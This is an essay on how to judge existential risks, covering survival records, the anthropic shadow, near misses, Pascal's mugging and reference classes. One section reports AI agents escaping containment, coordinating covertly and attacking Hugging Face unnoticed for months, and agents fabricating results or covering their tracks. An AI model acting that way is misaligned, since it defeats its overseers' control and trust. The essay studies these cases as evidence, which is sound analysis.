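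Humanity may have recovered from something much worse. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, as perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened, and says it could conceivably have reduced the human population to around a thousand. Someone who knew how few people were left might reasonably have concluded that the species would not recover, but it now numbers about eight billion.

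A long wait without recovery is evidence that a loss is permanent, but this evidence builds slowly. Suppose that a dictatorship is either permanent or has a 1% chance of falling each year, and that these two possibilities looked equally likely when it took power. If it can fall, it has a 61% chance of lasting fifty years (0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61). After fifty years, the odds that it is permanent have therefore risen only from even to about 1.65 to one. After two hundred years they are about 7.5 to one, which still leaves a 12% chance that the regime can fall.

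Evidence about what keeps people from recovering can be far more informative than waiting. In "Secret lock-in", a defector who explained how the dictators' technology worked might quickly settle whether recovery was still possible, a question that two centuries of failed revolts had left open.

### What eighty years of survival show

The same arithmetic applies to a danger that has not yet led to catastrophe. Suppose a technology has existed for 80 years, roughly the age of nuclear weapons, and its annual risk of causing an existential catastrophe is either 1% or 0.1%. If the risk is 1%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 80 years is 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or about 45%. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 0.999<sup>80</sup>, or about 92%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one by 92 to 45, or about two to one.

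She still gives the higher figure a probability of about a third. Averaged over both possibilities, her estimate of the risk for the next hundred years falls from 36% to 27%. The odds against the higher figure would reach twenty to one only after about 330 years of survival. Survival is much stronger evidence against very high risks, as the first row of this table shows.

| Annual risk | Chance of surviving 3 years | Chance of surviving 80 years |
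|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 97% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 92% |

If the technology is only three years old, the odds between an annual risk of 0.1% and one of 1% hardly move, from even to about 1.03 to one in favour of the lower risk. Even with a 10% annual risk, people would have a good chance of getting through three years unharmed. Most novel systems are in this position, so the fact that nothing terrible has happened yet gives little support to their defenders. It gives little to their critics either, since a harmless technology would also have three quiet years.

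The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year. AI systems become more capable each year, so this year's systems may be dangerous in ways that those of three years ago were not. A safe record with weaker systems does not show that more capable ones are safe.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

A much longer record supports stronger conclusions. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to limit the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has discovered. If the annual rate of extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving for *t* years is

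*e*<sup>−μ*t*</sup>

Fossils from Ethiopia suggest that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be about one in ten, and they think the true risk is likely below that too. If survival is counted from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the 1-in-87,000 figure drops to 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

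These limits depend on how well each rate would explain the record. They do not give the probability of each rate, so someone with strong independent grounds for believing in a high rate could still do so. However, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that their limits agree with other evidence, such as how long mammal species typically last and how often mass extinctions occur.

The limits apply only to dangers that have not grown since our ancestors faced them, such as asteroids and volcanoes. A natural disease that spreads by aeroplane is a borderline case. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee for nuclear war, biological warfare or human-caused climate change.

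They also show that if the risk varies over time, a record of survival limits only its average. A danger that was absent for 199,920 years and then stood at 1% a year for 80 years would have an average annual risk of about 1 in 250,000, well below both limits for *Homo sapiens*. The age of our species is therefore good evidence about the risk from supervolcanoes, which have been a danger throughout, but almost no evidence about the risk from AI, which is new.

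### The anthropic shadow

All these calculations treat survival as ordinary evidence. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because people cannot find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing, however common such catastrophes are. They call this blind spot the anthropic shadow.

The main example from Ćirković and colleagues can be illustrated with 200 planets like ours, each with an even chance of a giant eruption in the past million years. People survive such an eruption one time in ten. About 100 planets have no eruption, and people survive on 10 of the rest. That leaves 110 planets with people, and only one in eleven of these has had an eruption in that period. The true chance of an eruption is one half, which is 5.5 times as high. The gap widens as the eruptions become deadlier. For an event that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković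 and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on the past.

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to an argument about the safety of particle colliders. Some people had feared that a collider might make empty space collapse into a new state, destroying everything the collapse reached. The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays with far more energy than any collider produces have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without causing such a collapse. Ćirković and colleagues think this should not comfort anyone, since nobody would be here to discuss it if a cosmic ray had destroyed the Earth.

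They propose using evidence that does not depend on our own past, such as searches of the sky for asteroids. For the collapse of empty space, they cite a calculation by Tegmark and Bostrom based on when the Earth formed. If such collapses were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a collapse could stop them forming. The Earth formed rather late, so Tegmark and Bostrom infer that such collapses happen in the Milky Way less than once in a billion years.

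Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no such remedy is needed. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors would expect to see if they already knew that the chance of an eruption was one half. An assessor instead knows what happened and wants to infer the chance.

Suppose a planet's record covers 22 periods of a million years each, with eruptions in two of them. According to the shadow argument, the planet's people should suspect that the true chance per period is near one half. But if it were one half, the probability of exactly two eruptions in 22 periods would be about 1 in 18,000. If the chance is one in eleven, the probability is 28%. The people also had to survive both eruptions, but with a 10% chance of surviving each, the probability of that is 1% on either hypothesis, so it does not affect the comparison. The record is therefore about 5,000 times as probable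 if the chance is one in eleven as it is if the chance is one half.

The anthropic shadow is appealing partly because of analogies such as a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish with it learns little about how many small ones are in the pond. Thomas replies that this depends on where the net came from. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, humans' surviving long enough to study geology is evidence that eruptions that would wipe out humanity are rare, even though no human could have found one in the record.

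Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. She would have existed whatever happened here, so she can clearly treat our long survival as evidence. A human called Jack could know the same facts about both planets. The only relevant difference is that he also knows he is Jack and not Jill, and it is hard to see why that would be evidence about volcanoes.

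The reply's premise is disputed because, in these cases, the number of people who ever live depends on whether an eruption is fatal, and that number matters on some theories of how people should reason about their own place in the world. Thomas thinks people should set their beliefs by the known chances, as they do with coins, without waiting for a theory about observers. But one of the best-known of these theories, the self-sampling assumption, may not support the anthropic shadow either, according to the essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. It disputes, for example, the argument that even if a nuclear war had killed everyone in 99% of possible worlds, we would still have been born in one of the others, so surviving the Cold War is evidence of nothing.

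Another weakness of that claim is that many nuclear wars would leave survivors, whose descendants would know that a war had happened. Observers could therefore have found a nuclear war in their history.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the shadow undermines their limits on natural extinction. They supposed that early humans needed time to become capable of studying their own past. If this ability appeared by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the shadow changes the limits by less than a factor of two. This is because, if the extinction rate were high, most survivors would have developed the ability unusually quickly and would look back on a shorter history than ours. The limits fail only if the ability takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks they should not have made the correction at all, because surviving through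 that time is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, but the limits hold up on either view.

### Near misses

Survival alone does not show how close people came to disaster. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out war at between one in three and even, and the fact that no war followed is only weak evidence against his estimate. If a sceptic had put the chance of war at 1%, the probability of peace would have been 99% on the sceptic's estimate and 50% to 67% on Kennedy's. The peaceful outcome therefore favours the sceptic's estimate by a factor of two at most.

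If Kennedy was right, the crisis alone carried as much risk of all-out war as 80 years at an annual risk of 0.5% to 0.9%. The risk of an existential catastrophe was lower to the extent that survivors could have recovered. Kennedy's figure was also only a personal estimate. He knew far more about his own intentions than about those of the Soviet leaders, and nobody can rerun the crisis to check the figure.

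A near miss often leads some people to conclude that the danger is enormous and others to conclude that the safeguards work. The Cuban missile crisis gives some support to both views, because two nuclear powers came to the brink of war and then stepped back. But a safeguard that fails one time in three still has a two-in-three chance of passing its first test, so a single success is weak evidence that a safeguard is reliable.

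### AI agents that reached real systems

Near misses and smaller accidents are especially informative about new systems, whose record of survival is too short to show much. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had built the agents and meant to keep them isolated while it trained and tested them.

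METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a contractor for another nonprofit, Redwood Research. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and around 700 took part in the attack.

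The agents did real harm by compromising systems at Hugging Face and exposing some of OpenAI's internal data on the public internet. The activity had gone on for two months without anyone realising what the agents were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI admitted that it could have responded earlier and called the incident a "warning shot for us and the world".

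The incident was still not an existential catastrophe, because people had not permanently lost control. They were able to discover what had happened, investigate it and announce stronger safeguards.

To take such control, agents would first have to act against their developers' intentions and escape the environment meant to contain them. People would have to notice too late, or not at all. The agents would then need enough resources to resist every attempt to stop them, and would have to stay in control permanently. The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that agents can take the first two steps. It is partial evidence that people might notice too late, since they missed the activity for weeks but eventually found it. It is almost no evidence that agents could resist a determined effort to stop them, let alone do so permanently.

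Suppose that before July an assessor saw a 20% chance that agents would ever break out and attack an outside company together. She also thought that if they proved able to do this, there was a 1% chance that people would eventually lose control for good. Her overall estimate was therefore 0.2%. The incident raises the 20% to 100%, which brings her overall estimate to 1% if nothing else changes. But she may also need to revise the 1%. She might raise it because of the scale of the agents' cooperation, or lower it because people regained the upper hand.

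On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the same incident matters because attacks like it could gradually wear down digital security and public trust, even if no group of agents ever came close to taking control. An assessor looking only for signs of a takeover might dismiss a long series of attacks because each one was contained.

Anthropic and Meta also reported smaller incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that a METR review published in May 2026 had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents at four large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of these, agents fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks rather than attacking other companies. The count does not establish how often agents misbehave, because that would require knowing how many times they worked without incident,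 and companies decide for themselves which failures to report.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack also had limits. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI set the inquiry's terms, restricted it to the week of the attack, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The researchers used AI models to help analyse what the agents had done, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said these models often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily.

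After OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, partly to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Without that access, an assessor cannot tell whether the agents stopped because they had no tendency to go further or no opportunity to.

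## Judging whether a possibility deserves concern before it has a number

After establishing that a catastrophe has not happened, an assessor still has to decide whether to worry about it, often without a reliable probability. Bostrom argues in his 2013 paper that it is a mistake to set such a danger aside until someone can provide one.

### The cave and the lion

His argument runs roughly as follows.

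1. The probability that matters for a decision is the evidential one.
2. If people cannot tell whether something is safe, it is therefore risky in the sense that matters for their decision, like the cave that may hold a lion.
3. Humanity's long survival does not show that new technologies are safe.
4. No rigorous method gives precise probabilities for most of these dangers, but the fact that a risk is hard to quantify does not imply that it is negligible.

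Bostrom adds that so much is at stake that even a small probability could matter a great deal.

The fourth step is clearly right. Suppose a traveller finds fresh lion tracks outside one cave and bare rock outside another. He has no statistics on lions for either cave, but he should be more afraid of the first. How well people can measure a danger depends on what records they have, and those records can be poor even when the danger is large.

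For the same reason, a lack of records does not make a danger large. The traveller cannot work out the chance of a lion by counting possibilities, because the answer depends on how he lists them. If he lists a lion and no lion, the chance is 50%, but if he lists a lion, a bear and an empty cave, it is a third. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, rejects this method when analysts use it to treat all their climate or energy models as equally likely.

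On its own, the second step covers too many possibilities, because hardly anyone can be certain that anything is safe. The traveller cannot strictly rule out a lion in his hotel bathroom, for example. Bostrom avoids this by adding that it is rational to stay out of the cave if the expected harm of going in outweighs the expected benefit. If a storm gives the traveller a 5% chance of freezing to death outside, he should go in unless he thinks the lion is at least as likely to kill him. So he needs some idea of how likely the lion is to kill him, which requires evidence about lions.

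### Mere possibilities

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) calls reasoning that relies only on what could happen a "mere possibility argument". The argument can be negative (an action could lead to something bad, so nobody should take it) or positive (an action could lead to something good, so somebody should take it). Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small devices. Its critics feared that self-replicating machines might replace humanity, and some of its supporters hoped that it would bring frozen people back to life. He noticed that each side was fully aware of the uncertainty in the other's predictions but tended to play down the uncertainty in its own.

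Such arguments can be good ones. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should still listen, because he loses nothing worth having by putting the pistol down. A similar argument for stopping research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ is much less persuasive. The devices might turn out to be toxic after years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

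Anyone can produce an unlimited number of mere possibility arguments. Almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson proposes two tests to deal with this problem.

The test of alternative effects is to check whether the same action could, just as plausibly, have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. One of Hansson's examples is a flying robot the size of an insect. An army might use such robots to attack, but it might also use them to gather intelligence, and countries that know what their rivals are doing may be less likely to go to war. A critic could reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and a supporter could answer that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson doesn't settle the dispute, but he values the test because it makes both sides examine their assumptions.

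The test of alternative causes is to check whether the harm would be just as plausible without the action. Some people opposed nanotechnology because it might widen the gap between rich and poor. This is a weak reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular, because almost any useful technology might do the same, including whichever one would receive the funding instead.

Neither test requires numerical probabilities, but the opposite possibility must be at least as plausible as the original one, so an invented benefit cannot cancel a well-supported danger. If the two possibilities are equally plausible and equally important, the original argument fails, but this does not show that the action is a good idea.

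Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls such symmetry arguments "weak and preliminary" because more detailed reasoning will eventually replace them. This seems fair, but an assessor needs a preliminary test to decide which of the countless imaginable dangers to examine in detail. However, the test of alternative effects only helps her judge an action. If research on a dangerous virus might produce a vaccine, that is a reason to continue the research, but it does not make a laboratory leak less likely.

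### How much an assessor has to show

In a discussion of climate forecasts, Curry (2010) summarises Betz's two standards for calling a scenario possible. Under "modal inductivism", people accept a scenario only if they can infer from what they know that it is possible. Under "modal falsificationism", they may also invent scenarios freely and keep any that do not conflict with what they know.

The stricter standard can leave out real dangers. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used only computer models to set its range for future sea-level rise. As Betz points out, those models did not include the melting of the polar ice sheets, although scientists knew that it was an important cause of sea-level rise. It was therefore a mistake to treat a rise above the IPCC's range as impossible just because nobody had shown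 that it could happen. The IPCC has since added upper limits that do not depend only on the models.

Similarly, refuting every known version of a danger does not show that the danger is impossible. Physicists argued that no consistent theory allowed the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, to create a stable black hole that would swallow the Earth. Betz presumes the collider is safe, but notes that a theory nobody has thought of might allow such a black hole.

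The looser standard includes too much. It admits a hostile alien fleet heading for the Earth from beyond the reach of our telescopes, because such a fleet contradicts nothing we know. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, concludes that forecasters should distinguish several types of possibility. At a minimum, they can separate scenarios shown to be consistent with existing knowledge, those shown to conflict with it, and those for which neither has been shown.

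Consistency is still a weak test for deciding what to worry about. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, also requires a minimum of evidence. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could eventually raise sea levels by more than three metres, meets his standard. Scientists know how the collapse would happen, although they cannot say exactly when it would become irreversible. The possibility that 5G phone networks will ruin people's health does not meet it, however terrible the harm would be.

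Hopster also observes that anyone with grounds for calling an outcome a real possibility has some evidence for it, and could in principle turn that evidence into a rough probability, even if only a very wide range. Katzav (2025), however, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, defends describing uncertain climate outcomes as possibilities instead of giving them probabilities, against objections from the philosopher Corey Dethier. An assessor can leave this dispute open at first, because both approaches require her to state her evidence.

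### A checklist

She can examine any proposed danger with four questions.

1. What is the mechanism? She should be able to describe how the world could get from its present state to the endpoint she has specified. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the loss of any realistic chance of recovery.
2. What is the evidence for each link? Experiments, past events and well-tested theories all count. Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next, so she should mark each link separately as strong, weak or absent.
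3. Which barriers would have to fail? She should list whatever now stands in the way, such as laboratory containment, vaccines or the ability to switch off a machine. She should also find out whether these barriers have failed before and whether one event could defeat several of them at once.
4. Is there an equally supported opposite? If the same action is just as likely to prevent the catastrophe, or if the catastrophe is just as plausible whatever anyone does, it gives her no reason to prefer one course to another.

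Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, suggests three features that make a possibility more serious: it is new, its effects have no clear limits in space or time, and it interferes with a complex system. For example, a new organism that spreads by itself may have all three, while a chemical spill in one valley usually has none.

Demanding strong evidence for every link would be unreasonable, because the best evidence that a catastrophe can be permanent would be an actual permanent catastrophe. A possibility can sensibly be treated as serious if it meets three minimum conditions: no link in its mechanism conflicts with existing knowledge, some direct evidence supports the links that are peculiar to this danger, and no barrier is clearly sufficient to stop it.

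### Three possibilities compared

The table applies the checklist to an alien invasion, an engineered pandemic and a permanent loss of human control over advanced AI. The ratings are judgements about the evidence for each link, so a "weak" rating does not mean the link is improbable.

| | Alien invasion | Engineered pandemic | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source of the danger exists | Absent | Strong for altered pathogens, weak for one that could end civilisation | Strong for agents that evade containment, weak for systems able to take over |
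| It begins to do harm | Absent | Strong for accidents, weak for a deliberate attack on this scale | Strong |
| The harm spreads worldwide | Absent | Strong | Weak |
| Barriers fail | Weak | Strong for some, weak for all at once | Strong for some, weak for all at once |
| The loss is permanent | Weak | Weak | Absent |
| No equally supported opposite | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Astronomers have found thousands of planets around other stars but no life on any of them. Travel between stars breaks no known law of physics, but it is extremely slow with existing technology. Voyager 1, the most distant probe, would take more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. A civilisation that could make the journey quickly would probably be able to defeat us, so the later links are easier to believe than the earlier ones. But nobody has any evidence that such a civilisation exists or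 of what it would want. We have as much reason to expect visitors who would protect us as visitors who would kill us. There is also some evidence against the danger. The limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put on natural extinction also cover alien invasion, unless something people do now, such as sending out radio signals, has made it more likely.

Stating a probability confidently does not strengthen the case for concern. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay opposing governments' use of such estimates, gives the hypothetical example of its two writers announcing an 80% probability that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would take this seriously without asking for their evidence.

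Some of the steps that could lead to an engineered pandemic have already happened. In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. New natural diseases have repeatedly spread to most of the world. But to cause an existential catastrophe, a disease would have to be deadly enough, contagious enough and resistant enough to every countermeasure, and there is no evidence that anyone can make one.

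An assessor should distinguish, as Betz does, between what may be the case and what someone can bring about. The number of sun-like stars in our galaxy may be even, but nobody can make it so. Similarly, a disease that could end civilisation may be biologically possible even if no terrorist group can create it.

The final step is also weak, because the evidence that an engineered pandemic could kill everyone is much worse than the evidence that it could kill hundreds of millions of people. A fungal disease appears to have driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction, but people live almost everywhere, can isolate themselves and can develop vaccines.

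The best direct evidence for loss of control over AI is the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Like the imaginary paperclip machine, agents might also resist control because resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this depends on the system and its circumstances, so a capable AI will not necessarily seek power.

The barriers are harder to judge. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "capability–control gap" for the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can do to restrain them, but nobody has a common scale for measuring the two. Even if the gap is widening, control may still be adequate if the safeguards started with a large enough margin. There is no direct evidence that an AI system could indefinitely resist governments determined to shut it down. Gradual disempowerment would not require such resistance, but we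 would still need an explanation of why people could never recover their influence.

Advanced AI might also prevent other catastrophes, for example by helping to develop vaccines. That possibility matters a great deal to the decision whether to build it, but it is not evidence that people would keep control of it. The danger also passes Hansson's test of alternative causes, because people could not lose control of advanced AI if nobody built it.

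Alien invasion is therefore a mere possibility, while the other two are serious ones. For both, the evidence for a severe disaster is much stronger than for a permanent loss.

### Pascal's mugging

Some people would object that an alien invasion deserves attention anyway, because the loss would be so large that even a minute probability should count. Bostrom's 2009 dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* shows where this reasoning can lead. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger reward. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger claims to have magical powers and raises his offer.

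Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10<sup>15</sup> that the mugger is telling the truth. The mugger then promises him 10<sup>17</sup> extra days of happy life. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 100 days, which is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can promise more days.

Bostrom's figures raise a similar worry. On his most cautious estimate, the future could contain 10<sup>16</sup> lives, so he calculates that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives (10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>). By that reasoning, anyone who claims that their project would achieve this has a stronger case for funding than almost every hospital in the world, yet nobody could check a change that small. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to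 inform policy* compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

One way philosophers have tried to justify refusing Pascal's mugger is to put an upper limit on how valuable any outcome can be, so that he cannot keep raising the value of his offer. But near the limit, saving another billion lives would add almost no value, which is hard to accept.

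Another approach is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This is simple, and most people do something like it every day. But if a million people each ignore an independent one-in-a-million chance of destroying a city, there is a 63% chance that at least one city will be destroyed.

Pascal could also treat bigger promises as less believable, because a liar can name any number but very few people could ever deliver 10<sup>17</sup> days of happiness. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. But applied strictly, this rule would make it almost impossible to convince people that they could affect a vast future, even at a time when they really could.

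Hansson's test of alternative effects suggests a further reply, which is that some other being might punish Pascal just as severely for giving in to muggers. If he has no more reason to believe in the reward than in the punishment, the two cancel out. But the evidence for each has to balance almost exactly, because with stakes this large, slightly better evidence for either would decide the matter.

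Each of these replies has a drawback. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that any theory of how to compare uncertain prospects does at least one of three unattractive things: it sometimes gives up a certain good for a tiny chance of something enormous, sometimes passes up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or ranks options inconsistently.

An assessor can avoid much of the difficulty by considering the evidence before the stakes. Hopster accepts that a greater harm justifies precautions on weaker evidence, but only once the evidence has reached a minimum level. The evidence for the claim made by Pascal's mugger never reaches that level, so the size of his promise is irrelevant. Critics say this makes decisions depend too heavily on where the minimum is set. Hopster replies that the minimum may be vague, but some cases are clearly above it and others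 clearly below.

A risk of several per cent deserves attention even if the stakes are not astronomical. If there is a 5% chance that everyone will die this century, reducing it to 4.9% saves about eight million lives in expectation, counting only a population the size of today's. People buy insurance and refuse operations because of much smaller probabilities. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10% to 20% for the total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question. If those estimates are even roughly right, there is a case for concern regardless of how many people might live in the next billion years.

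But an estimate of several per cent avoids the problem in Pascal's mugging only if some evidence supports it, because a large probability can also be invented, like the 80% chance of an alien landing. A small probability can be respectable if there is good evidence for it, as there is for the chance of a large asteroid impact. The mugger's one in 10<sup>15</sup> is both tiny and invented. Pascal could as easily have said one in 10<sup>25</sup>, which would have cut the expected gain from 100 days to less than a thousandth of a second, and no evidence could show which figure was better.

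Many small donations could together reduce a well-supported 5% risk substantially, even if each one reduces it by only a minute amount. This distinguishes a single donor from Pascal, who would still have almost no chance of a reward after paying a thousand muggers.

### Grounds for investigating and grounds for acting

A possibility can deserve concern without justifying an expensive response. Suppose a council worries that an old dam above a town has a hidden crack, and puts the chance at one in ten. A cracked dam would have a 5% chance of collapsing this year, and a sound one would have a 0.01% chance. A collapse would cost £10 billion. Draining the reservoir would prevent a collapse but cost £100 million.

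The expected cost of leaving the dam alone is about £51 million, so on these figures the council should not drain the reservoir. But it should be willing to pay up to £40 million for an inspection that would reveal whether there is a crack. It would then drain the reservoir only if there was one, which would cut its expected costs to about £11 million, excluding the cost of the inspection. A £1 million inspection would be worth the money as long as the chance of a crack was above one in 400, so the council can decide to inspect the dam while still very unsure how likely a crack is.

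Investigating an existential risk rarely gives such a clear answer, and it has drawbacks. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* argues that speculative scenarios about the brain have taken attention that could have gone to problems in treating patients. Some investigations are also dangerous. An experiment to find out whether a virus could become more contagious might create the more contagious strain that people fear. But the effort and expense of reading laboratory safety records or testing an AI system in a properly isolated environment are small compared with the harm at issue, and a serious possibility is usually reason enough to do it.

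Burdensome measures need further support. Hopster points out that there must be some grounds for thinking the remedy would reduce the harm, and that the remedy must not be worse than the danger. Evidence that engineered pandemics are possible does not show that a national ban on some kind of research would make them less likely, because the work might move to less careful laboratories abroad.

Governments also have to justify their actions to the people those actions burden. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. It argues that an unsupported probability does not justify this restriction, and that governments should choose policies that would be useful even if the existential risk were negligible. It also claims that restricting AI development would probably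 increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful either. The same reader thought policies should also be useful if the risk turns out to be high.

The reader's point seems right, and some measures meet both conditions. Monitoring for new diseases would save lives in natural outbreaks even if nobody engineered a pandemic. Independent investigations of serious AI incidents, like those METR has called for, would also help prevent ordinary security failures. Halting AI development would be much more expensive, and the evidence that loss of control is a serious possibility is not enough to justify it. Supporters of a halt would also have to show that it would reduce the risk enough to justify what people would give up, including any protection advanced AI might offer against other catastrophes.

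## Estimating the probability of an event without precedent

Once an assessor has judged a possibility serious, she can estimate its probability in four main ways. She can extrapolate from past events with the help of physics, use the frequency of similar events, divide the event into steps and estimate each one, or ask people who have thought hard about the subject. Each method needs less evidence than the one before, and most existential risks lack the evidence for the first two.

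### Frequencies and physical models

The method that needs the most evidence works reasonably well for asteroids. Nobody has seen a large asteroid devastate the world, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. Impacts become rarer with size in a fairly regular way, so scientists can extend the pattern to sizes nobody has observed. To use invented figures, if impacts with one unit of energy happened once a decade and every tenfold increase in energy made them five times rarer, an impact ten million times as energetic would happen about once in 780,000 years (10 × 5<sup>7</sup>).

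The next step is to work out how large an impact would cause a worldwide disaster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain how in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics show roughly how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and make agriculture collapse. The frequency of impacts above that threshold gives the probability of the disaster.

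The extrapolation would be wrong if large asteroids did not follow the same pattern as small ones, but astronomers could find the error by counting large asteroids through telescopes. The estimate of the threshold is harder to check. It also covers only the collapse of agriculture, so even in this favourable case the method gives a much rougher estimate of permanent loss than of the disaster itself.

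The asteroid estimate also assumes that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. One reader of the essay pointed out that people probably would try if astronomers found a large one on a collision course. A forecaster who felt certain that they would succeed could put the risk at almost zero, but somebody would still need to build the spacecraft. It makes more sense to estimate the danger without a response first, and then how much a response would reduce it.

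AI has no such natural baseline. Without human activity there would be no AI, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. Two assessors who give different figures may therefore be assuming different amounts of safety work. The reader's conclusion that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless seems too strong, because an assessor can state the level of precaution she assumes.

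A reliable theory can sometimes take the place of a long record of past events. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel and that his behaviour is otherwise predictable. Nobody has a theory like that for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power a machine would need to match a person by assuming that it must perform about as many calculations as a human brain. They must also assume how many calculations a brain performs, and their prediction would not show whether people could keep control of the machine.

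### Reference classes

An assessor can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened from the frequency of events that resemble it. The set of past cases she uses is called a reference class. A car insurer might start with all the drivers in a customer's city, then narrow the class to drivers of the same age with the same type of car. Each class gives a slightly different estimate of accident risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that these estimates might vary by 20%, which is close enough for an insurance company.

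Political events are harder to classify. In 2015 many people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had done. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, says a forecaster could still have classed a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. He thinks this reasoning is useful even for events as surprising as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

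For human extinction caused by AI, the choice of class determines almost everything. Consider three that an assessor might try.

- Mammal species: a typical one lasts about a million years, which suggests a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century.
- Other human species: several were alive when *Homo sapiens* began to spread around the world, and all of them are now extinct. If AI will be to us as we were to them, this suggests a risk close to 100%.
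- Frightening technologies: suppose she lists twenty inventions that people once feared would end civilisation. None of them has. A common rule for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it did not, which gives 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. If she can think of two hundred such inventions, the answer falls to 0.5%.

These answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about AI, not because of the facts about the past. An assessor who uses mammals as the reference class assumes that AI adds nothing to the ordinary dangers a species faces. One who uses extinct humans assumes that machines will become much more capable rivals, and one who uses past inventions assumes that AI is a technology like the others. People disagree about these very assumptions, so choosing a class means taking a side. The method has failed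 when sensible classes give answers that differ by a factor of thousands.

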